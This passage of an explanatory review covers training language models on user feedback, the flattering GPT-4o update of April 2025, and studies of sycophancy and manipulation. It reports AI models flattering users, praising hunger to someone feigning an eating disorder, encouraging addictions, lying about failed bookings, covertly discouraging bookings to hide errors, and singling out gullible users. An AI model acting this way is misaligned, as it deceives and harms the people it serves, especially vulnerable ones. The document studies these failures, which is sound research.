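4. The conversation up to the disputed answer became the prompt, and ChatGPT's original answer became the rejected response. GPT-4 wrote the preferred response with the summary in its instructions, along with a reminder to be safe.

The researchers checked the second step with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between humans. Complaints are harder to identify, and the method uses them most.

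The process produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model being trained wrote both responses and saw the summary only when writing the preferred one. GPT-4 then checked the pairs by comparing the two responses in each, using the summary as a checklist. It judged the preferred response better over 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written it, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. Shi and colleagues therefore discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check, leaving between 9,194 and 11,509 for each model.

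They trained three small models, first by fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback prompts, with responses written by either GPT-4 or the model being trained. GPT-4 picked the better response without relying on user complaints. The table gives the 2024 results on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

| Training data | Phi 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
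|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4's answers | 34.9% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's answers | 32.5% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| WildFeedback, the model's own answers | 29.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |
| UltraFeedback, the model's own answers | 27.2% | 28.8% | 38.3% |

WildFeedback did better than UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, usually by about two points, but training on UltraFeedback produced most of the same improvement. For Phi 3 with GPT-4's answers, WildFeedback added 10.6 points and UltraFeedback added 8.2. The two datasets contain different prompts, so the 2.4-point difference may come from more realistic questions rather than from the complaints.

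The advantage was larger on 540 held-out WildChat requests that had drawn complaints. GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback in 45.5% of cases and the one trained on UltraFeedback in 38.8%. When GPT-4 judged with the user's wishes as a checklist, it preferred the WildFeedback model in 50.8%. The checklist makes the test more relevant to users, but it comes from the same kind of GPT-4 summary that shaped the training data. If GPT-4 consistently misread complaints, responses that fit the misreading would be rated as better in both the training data and the test.

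### DRIFT: real complaints and fresh answers

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) does not use the stronger model. Its version of the WildFeedback data had 10,467 conversations containing dissatisfaction and 4,378 containing satisfaction. In only 491 conversations was a complaint followed by a revised answer that satisfied the user. These provided natural preference pairs for a first round of DPO.

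In each round of the main training that follows, the current model writes a new answer using the complaint and an instruction to improve. This new answer becomes the preferred response, and the answer that drew the complaint is the rejected one. One pass of DPO on these pairs updates the model, which then writes the preferred responses for the next round.

The gradient of the DPO loss shows why the source of each response matters:

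$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,w\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

Here *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the policy comes to favour the preferred response. If the two responses become similar, the terms in brackets nearly cancel and the model stops learning. This can happen when a model writes both responses. It also happens in SPIN, an earlier method that trains the model to prefer a fixed set of good answers to its own, once the model can imitate those answers.

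DRIFT keeps the preferred and rejected responses distinct because the rejected ones came from another model and never change. The preferred responses improve as the model improves, whereas a stored set of them would eventually be worse than what the model could write.

Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with SPIN, which used the answers that had satisfied users, and with iterative DPO, in which the model generated both responses but received the complaint only when generating the preferred one. They tested Qwen2.5 models on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The table shows each method's best score within two rounds.

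| Method | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | 42.9 | 47.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 58.4 |

Over five rounds, the 7B model trained with DRIFT peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. The models trained with the other two methods scored highest in the first round and then declined.

The paper's headline gains on WildBench, relative to the starting scores, are 6.23% (3.0 points) for the 7B model and 7.61% (4.2 points) for the 14B model. The 14B gain came from training on UltraFeedback, where responses were rejected based on low GPT-4 scores rather than user complaints. With real complaints, the 14B model gained 5.97% (3.3 points).

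Longer answers explain part of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. The 7B model's win rate rose by 9.0 points, but by only 3.0 after correction for length. Of the 14B versions trained on real complaints, the one with the highest win rate gained 12.1 points, or 1.8 after the correction.

DRIFT never checks that the new answer is better than the old one. The new answer probably was better in most cases, because users were complaining about answers from 2023 OpenAI models. On WildBench, an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 scored 30.0, far below either Qwen model before training. This may also explain why SPIN did so badly, since it taught Qwen to imitate answers from a weaker model.

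A company training on complaints about its latest model would lose this advantage, because the new answers would come from nearly the same model as the rejected ones and might repeat their faults. A useful control would be to replace the rejected answers with old ChatGPT answers that drew no complaint. If DRIFT worked as well with those, the model would mainly be learning to write less like an old chatbot.

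### When the complaint makes training worse

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that using the content of users' complaints helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. GPT-4o-mini wrote three sets of new answers, each covering 20,000 requests. The first set answered random requests, the second answered requests that had drawn complaints, and the third revised the original answers to those same requests using the complaints. The researchers then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the requests and new answers. They also tried KTO, treating praised answers as liked and criticised ones as disliked.

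The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench requests are about five times as long. The WildBench scores come from a different judging set-up from DRIFT's, so they are not comparable with DRIFT's scores.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
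| Original answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Reading the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench for both models. On WildBench, it left Vicuna worse than before training, and Mistral scored 20 points lower than it did with new answers to the same requests.

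A likely reason is that the training teaches the model to predict what users will ask for next. For example, if a user asks for a chart and then complains that the vertical axis has no label, the revised answer includes the label, and the model learns to add one unasked. Such additions are good guesses when a request is short and vague, but a detailed WildBench request already specifies what the user wants, so additions can depart from the instructions.

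The revisions were also no better than fresh answers. A reward model rated GPT-4o-mini's revision above its fresh answer in only 44% of WildChat cases when given both the request and the complaint, and in 9% when given only the original request.

The user's prompt may also be at fault. The researchers scored prompts on seven qualities, such as how specific and complex they were. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the average score was 0.31 for random prompts, 0.23 for prompts that led to complaints, and 0.18 for prompts that led to praise. Many of the praised prompts were attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

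WildChat's prompts scored between 0.31 and 0.33 in all three groups, so the link between feedback and prompt quality depends on who uses the service. But praise in WildChat clustered in creative requests, so a model trained on that praise could favour creative writing, just as a model trained on hearts favours companionship. Refusals explain few of the complaints in either log, since they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common among criticised answers as among others.

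### Learning from a user's history

The same complaint can mean different things from different people, so *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* combines the user's latest message with a summary of their earlier conversations, which the researchers call a persona. A persona might record that someone likes statistics or prefers short answers.

They first replaced ChatGPT's answers in WildChat with answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the model they planned to train. When a user's next message contained feedback, Llama revised its answer, and DPO trained it to prefer the revision, with the persona in the prompt. The rejected answer is therefore typical of the model being trained, but the user never saw it. For example, a complaint that ChatGPT left out the dates is misleading if Llama's answer included them.

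Many requests have no follow-up, so a second version uses only the request and the persona. Llama generates 64 answers, and a reward model that also receives the persona as input picks the best and worst for training.

A language model compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, estimating how each user would rate them. The original Llama's answers won 32.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the model trained on revisions and 51.3% for the model trained on persona-based rewards. Ten human participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases, respectively.

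Variety among users also helped. Training on short histories from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users.

The researchers also tested feedback on mathematics, using simulated users who pointed out a wrong step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. These complaints were more reliable than those in a chat log because human annotators had already marked which steps were wrong.

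### How much of the gain comes from the user?

In most of these methods, a language model decides what counts as a complaint and then writes the better answer, so the trained model might have improved just as much without the user's feedback. Several experiments include a control that leaves out what the user said, which gives a rough measure of how much the feedback helped.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned one Mistral model on 8,448 answers that users had praised and, as a control, another on the same number of random answers from the log. In the other controls, the model being trained wrote its new answers without seeing the user's complaint.

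| Experiment | Before training | Without the user's feedback | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised answers: wins against the untrained Mistral | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Llama's revisions: wins against ChatGPT's answers | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama's revisions: AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| DRIFT, 7B model: WildBench | 48.7 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

(The 50% in the first row is what a model would score against an identical copy.)

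The user's feedback accounts for about 11% of the gain in the first row, 29% in the second, 3% in the third and 21% in the fourth. On AlpacaEval 2, DRIFT did slightly better without reading the complaints. In the Mistral experiment, using KTO to add complaints as disliked examples raised the win rate only from 78% to 79%.

Except in the first row, the controls still use some information from users, because their requests are ones that led to complaints. DRIFT's control also keeps the criticised answer as the rejected response. But knowing which requests led to complaints seems to help little on general benchmarks. In the GPT-4o-mini experiments, new answers to random requests did as well as or better on WildBench than new answers to requests that led to complaints. DRIFT's largest gain on WildBench came from data without any user complaints.

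Part of the improvement also comes from reward models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports a gain of 2.5 points on the user-based test when training on Llama's revisions without filtering, and about 23 points after using reward models to remove poor examples. Much of what the model learned may therefore have come from the preferences built into the reward models, with the chat log mainly supplying realistic requests.

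But these benchmarks probably understate what users contribute. AlpacaEval 2 tests whether a model answers well in general, but its questions don't come with a user whose tastes the model could learn. In a separate test of how well answers suited a particular WildChat user, the Llama model trained on feedback won 62.5% of the time when given that user's persona, compared with 54.6% for the control given the same persona. The judge also relied on a language model's summary of the user, so people would have to confirm the result.

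For general ability, then, a developer can get most of the benefit by having a good model answer users' requests again. The complaints seem more useful for learning what a particular person wants.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses no stronger model, which removes one source of doubt about where any improvement comes from. The model recalculates the probability of each word in an answer after reading the user's next message, and training moves its original probabilities towards the new ones. If a user asks for metric units, "miles" becomes less likely and "kilometres" more likely. Training this way on WildChat improved performance on standard benchmarks without harming other abilities. The model still has to interpret the complaint, so measuring how much the user's words added would require a control with follow-ups from unrelated conversations.

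### Mouse and eye movements

Developers can also look for feedback that doesn't need a language model to interpret it. Chang and colleagues tested this by tracking the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers. The workers chose unfamiliar topics, asked at least three questions about each, and judged the answers. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, they compared two chatbots side by side.

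The website recorded the mouse position and estimated point of gaze about ten times a second. The researchers turned these records into features such as how far the user had read and how long they had spent on each answer. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted which answer the user preferred. It was 64% accurate, compared with about 55% using text alone. Accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data were most informative for long answers, because users had to scroll to read them.

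The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the examples they later used for testing. With all the features, accuracy was 61%.

They then used the predictions to train eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using a version of DPO that allows for wrong labels. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

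| Source of the preferences | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Text-only reward model | 0.12 |
| Mouse data | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze data | 0.19 |
| The workers' stated preferences | 0.11 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the advantage of mouse data over the text-only model is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but the trained models worse, perhaps because the random forest fit noise in the webcam data.

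Another odd result is that guesses based on the mouse worked better than the workers' stated preferences. This may be partly because the training method could use the confidence of each guess. The stated preferences had no confidence level, so the researchers used a different version of DPO for them. All the gains are small on a ten-point scale, and a human check covered only 30 questions for one model.

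Chang and colleagues warn that their work could encourage companies to track users' mouse or even eye movements without consent. The researchers saved no video and asked the workers for consent, but ordinary users might never be asked. Users know when they are sending a typed complaint, but few think of their mouse movements as a message to the company. The risk is greater for mouse tracking because a website can do it without asking for camera access. Mouse movements were also the more valuable signal in this experiment.

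## ChatGPT, April 2025: thumbs-up data and the flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

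OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the failure to excessive focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the checks in more detail.

### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
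| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first account |
| Friday 2 May | Published its second account |

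OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with sayings that praised hunger.

### How a new reward can weaken an old one

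OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Its teams usually test changes to the training separately, then combine them in a single model. This update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs ratings, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

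Adding a reward can do this even if nobody touches the old one. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs reward has a share *w* of the total weight, the frank answer leads by

$$(1-w)\cdot 1 - w\cdot 3 = 1 - 4w$$

The flattering answer wins once the thumbs reward has more than a quarter of the weight.

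Changes that seem harmless alone can also do harm together. Suppose the frank answer's reward starts 1 point higher than the flattering answer's, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. One change leaves a lead of 0.6 and two leave 0.2, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the frank answer over the flattering one by about 400 after one change and about 7 after two, but divide them by about 7 after all three. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so these numbers only illustrate how a small shift in the rewards can reverse a model's behaviour.

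### Why the checks passed

| Check before release | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Did not stop the release | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users | Users seemed to like it | Judged by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage |
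| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |

OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, then counted thumbs ratings in the A/B test as evidence that the model was better. Those ratings were likely to rise whether the answers had improved or had only become more pleasing. Chai avoided part of this problem by comparing its reward models on retention, which none of them had learned to predict.

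A small test is also bad at finding rare harm. If one user in 10,000 has a dangerous conversation each week, a test with 10,000 users will include about one such user. A release to 500 million users will include about 50,000, and some of them will post what they saw.

Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers were mostly concerned about a change in tone and style, but some warned that the model's behaviour felt wrong. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good evaluations and an apparently successful A/B test, and chose to release the model, which it later called "the wrong call". The company was also researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not yet made that work part of its release checks.

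### Did the thumbs data cause it?

OpenAI has established that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with other changes, and that the resulting model was markedly more sycophantic. Its explanation of what caused the sycophancy is an inference, which it calls an "early assessment", and it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published a training run that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

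Other parts of the update could have contributed. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to the first account, the update also adjusted the default personality to feel more intuitive, and making a personality warmer can easily make it flattering. The same account describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of OpenAI's training, while the second describes the thumbs reward as an addition. These can both be true if earlier models learned from the ratings in some other way. In that case, the update changed how much the ratings counted, but outsiders don't know the size of the change.

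OpenAI could separate the causes by training eight models, one for each combination of the feedback, memory and data changes. If the changes interacted as in the example above, removing any one of them would have prevented the failure, so none could be singled out as the cause. But one change may have been enough to cause the failure. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial individually, but its evaluations did not track sycophancy, so it could have missed the problem in those individual tests too.

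The best reason to suspect the thumbs reward comes from other companies' products. Meta's assistant became more cheerful and less helpful when hearts counted towards its reward, and training on thumbs-up ratings led another Meta team's reward model to favour flattery. Models trained on the approval of simulated users have learned to manipulate them. The thumbs reward therefore probably contributed to the failure, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it was the main cause.

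### What OpenAI has changed since

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- test for sycophancy before release;
- give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- collect and use feedback in ways that favour long-term satisfaction;
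- let users choose between several default personalities;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The clearest follow-up came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's responses for sycophancy and using the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, the main model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

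These reductions are large, and they were measured against the latest GPT-4o rather than the version OpenAI had withdrawn. But a model can learn to satisfy a sycophancy grader just as it can learn to please users. If similar graders produced both the training reward and the test results, the figures may overstate the improvement. They also don't show what OpenAI did with the thumbs reward.

GPT-5 continued to learn from user behaviour through at least its router, which decides which model should answer a message. The router trains on measured correctness and on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. This training cannot make any of the models more flattering, because the router only chooses between finished models, but the router could learn to send people to whichever model flatters them most. The correctness signal matters because of this risk.

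OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update to how the model responds to users in distress. OpenAI made the update with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, and it reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had expanded its standard safety review to include tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may be experiencing delusions or mania. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI also published tests of how the model behaves with users under 18.

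GPT-4o remained available until 13 February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, and it was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. In October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, the Hungarian news report *Egy korszak véget ér* (PCWPlus) described OpenAI as putting growing emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

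### People rate flattering advice highly

OpenAI published no ratings from its A/B test of the GPT-4o update, so we cannot tell from the update whether users in general prefer flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study later published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models sided with the user on nearly 12,000 prompts about personal and social matters.

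| Prompts | Number | Human answers that sided with the user | Model answers that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 86% |
| Reddit posts whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | – | 47% |

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) and Fortune (2026) report that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This headline figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the gaps in the first two rows are 47 and 51 points, which average 49. If so, the models sided with users more than twice as often as people did on requests for advice.

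The first row is the best evidence of flattery. For the second, the researchers chose only posts whose writers were at fault, so a model that answered at random would also have sided with about half of them. A test on posts whose writers were in the right would help separate flattery from poor judgment. The first and third rows count only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. This excluded more than two thirds of the typical model's answers, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included them.

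They then ran two randomised experiments with paid participants. In one, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post and read a response that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table compares the flattering and critical conditions by participants' ratings of the responses and their views of the conflict.

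| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |

People therefore gave better ratings to the version that left them less willing to apologise. They were also about equally likely to call either version objective, so users asked to report flattery would probably miss much of it. The flattery is often hard to spot. In an example from Stanford, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and suggested it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

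In the live chats, the researchers told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some participants may have disliked it for being unfair. This weakness matters for training because a model that weighed both sides might have earned ratings as good as the flatterer's. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so a participant who felt less need to apologise was not necessarily mistaken. The imagined conflicts avoid this second problem because Reddit's readers had already judged the author to be in the wrong.

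Both experiments measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation. The published version has more than 2,400 participants and reaches the same main conclusions, but a developer would still need to know whether people actually repair fewer relationships.

### Ratings before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of Claude, uses real conversations and users' thumbs ratings. It looks for three ways a chatbot could disempower someone: distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgment with its own, or taking over personal decisions, for example by writing a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for distorting reality in about 1 in 1,300, for replacing moral judgment in 1 in 2,100 and for taking over decisions in 1 in 6,000. Flattering agreement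 was the most common way for a conversation to distort reality.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to classify each one and to check for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on Claude's advice.

| Type of distortion | Ratings where there was a moderate or severe risk | Ratings where there were signs that it had happened |
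|---|---|---|
| Picture of reality | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users who had sent a message drafted by Claude sometimes came back to say that the message didn't sound like them, or that they should have trusted their intuition. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept it and continued to rate the conversation well. Collecting ratings later might therefore help identify bad relationship advice, but not conversations that led someone to believe a conspiracy theory.

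The method itself partly explains the reversal. The classifier often identified a harmful action by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. It also identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. This problem affects the above-average ratings in the middle column less, because there the classifier rated the risk in the conversation, whether or not the user had shown regret.

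Those ratings don't prove that users prefer disempowering answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The pattern held across all topics, so it isn't simply due to people giving higher ratings when they talk about relationships.

### What users still notice

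User feedback also helped reveal the GPT-4o failure during two days of monitoring, after OpenAI's evaluations and A/B test had missed it. OpenAI still considers thumbs data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can tell when an answer doesn't fit what they meant to ask or when its code fails, which an annotator reading the answer in isolation may miss.

For this reason, a developer could treat thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently. A reviewer can read the conversations that received a thumbs-down and decide whether each answer was bad or merely unwelcome. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings has no such check, and the model can increase it by pleasing people.

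Replacing users with hired annotators would not remove the bias. *Who's in Charge?* cites 2023 research showing that human feedback in general can encourage sycophancy. The people who preferred flattering answers in Cheng's experiments were paid online workers, as many annotators are. The GPT-4o version in that study dates from November 2024, so models were already siding too readily with users before the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings.

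Reward models that companies train for broader aims don't necessarily correct the problem either. Anthropic's researchers had one Claude model write 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to get them. Another Claude model answered each conversation 32 times, and the researchers selected among its answers with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger groups did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Such a reward is better than one that favours disempowering answers, as raw thumbs data might, but it does little to discourage them.

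Annotators have one advantage when the subject is a personal conflict, because the answer isn't about them. In Cheng's study, Reddit readers who didn't know the poster readily said that the poster was wrong, while participants who took the poster's place preferred to hear otherwise. An outsider can probably judge whether advice about a quarrel was fair better than the user can, although the user is in a better position to tell whether code ran.

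## Simulated users who can be manipulated: what models learn from approval

Outsiders can't tell how much of the GPT-4o update's flattery came from users' ratings, but a simulation can isolate their effect. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models only on the approval of simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful answers. The models learned to encourage addictions and to lie about bookings. When only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, the models mostly limited it to those users.

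### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 conversation openings for them. Training then went in rounds:

1. The current model answers users in a fresh set of conversations.
2. A second language model takes the user's perspective and rates each answer from 1 to 10.
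3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. One pass of KTO, which trains directly on single good or bad labels, produces the model for the next round.

The team used rankings because the simulated users were very bad at giving occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings when asked directly. The team stopped training when the ratings levelled off and examined the version with the highest ratings, as a company probably would.

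| Setting | The user's situation | Why a harmful answer earns approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels a strong urge to gamble, drink, steal or the like | The user wants permission | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails | The user can't see the failure | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something risky | The user enjoys it and rates later answers higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
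| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | The user likes agreement | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, Llama behaved well in almost every conversation, though it misbehaved in some in the advice setting and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on hiding it from colleagues.

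KTO can only learn from answers the model itself writes, yet training reached behaviour surprisingly far from where the model began. Small steps can add up quickly. Suppose answers are scored by how much they indulge the user, and the scores follow a bell curve. The top sixteenth lie on average almost two standard deviations above the mean. If each round moves the model's average score a quarter of the way towards that group's average and the spread stays the same, then after six rounds the typical answer is as indulgent as only about 1 in 600 answers were at the start.

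### Singling out susceptible users

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers. That is plausible for the booking failures, which no user could see, but not for therapy, where many people would resent being encouraged to drink. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into susceptible users (the paper calls them "gameable"), who approved of harmful encouragement, and others, who disapproved. The model's input included notes that described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

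Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It treated susceptible users about as badly as it did when such users were much more common. In one comparison, the same model received two openings that differed only in the user's character traits, and it gave harmful encouragement only to the gullible user.

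A simple calculation shows when this kind of targeting pays. Let *q* be the chance that a user is susceptible, given everything the model can see. If harmful encouragement gains *G* in ratings from a susceptible user and loses *L* with anyone else, it raises the average rating when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{L}{G}$$

If 2% of users are susceptible, the prior odds that a given user is susceptible are 1 to 49. When *G* and *L* are equal, the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. The notes contained such a clue because Claude had written the traits to specification.

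Williams and colleagues worried that a word like "gullible" made the task too easy, so they tried other clues.

| Difference between the two groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour, red or blue | The model learned to target users who liked red, faster than it had learned from gullibility |
| No notes, but fairly clear differences in what users wrote | It also learned faster |
| No notes, and only faint differences in what users wrote | It struggled after one message but succeeded after two |
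| Identical openings | 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, and 20% of the others |

The colour test shows that the model needs only something that predicts who will approve, not a concept of vulnerability. But half the users in these tests were susceptible, so even a weak clue was enough. The 2% result depended on an obvious clue. It is still unknown whether a model would find users who are both rare and hard to recognise.

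In a blog post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team argues that the number of susceptible users in the training data matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If they are right, larger services are more exposed, because even a tiny share of their users is many people.

Picking only the highest ratings can also give a small group of users more influence. If conversations from all users are ranked together and harmful encouragement earns the highest ratings, the 2% of users who are susceptible could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up labels, since only the top 6.25% of conversations get one. Thumbs data from real users could have a similar bias if people who feel validated are especially likely to click.

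### Safety data and filters

Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The examples came from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They probably failed because they included no users like the susceptible ones, so the model could behave well on the safety examples without changing how it treated users who rewarded harm.

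Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best, and using the strict scale and the thumbs-down examples together did not combine their benefits.

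In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user will eventually discover a missing ticket, but may never realise that the question about the weather was there to hide an error. GPT-4o-mini let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as a form of deception.

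The therapy and political filters failed for a different reason. They removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the trained model was far more harmful than the examples that remained. Among the answers that passed, slightly more indulgent ones still got higher ratings, and the model apparently continued that trend beyond the filter's cutoff. The blog post concludes that removing every harmful example may not be enough if users consistently prefer the more harmful of two acceptable answers.

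Newer judges also have trouble detecting subtle manipulation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave customer-service chatbots a hidden sales goal and collected 619,600 replies. They asked language models to separate ordinary sales talk from replies that used a customer's distress, money worries or other circumstances as a reason to buy. Without special training, the best judges averaged 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Small classifiers trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also saw the customer's message.

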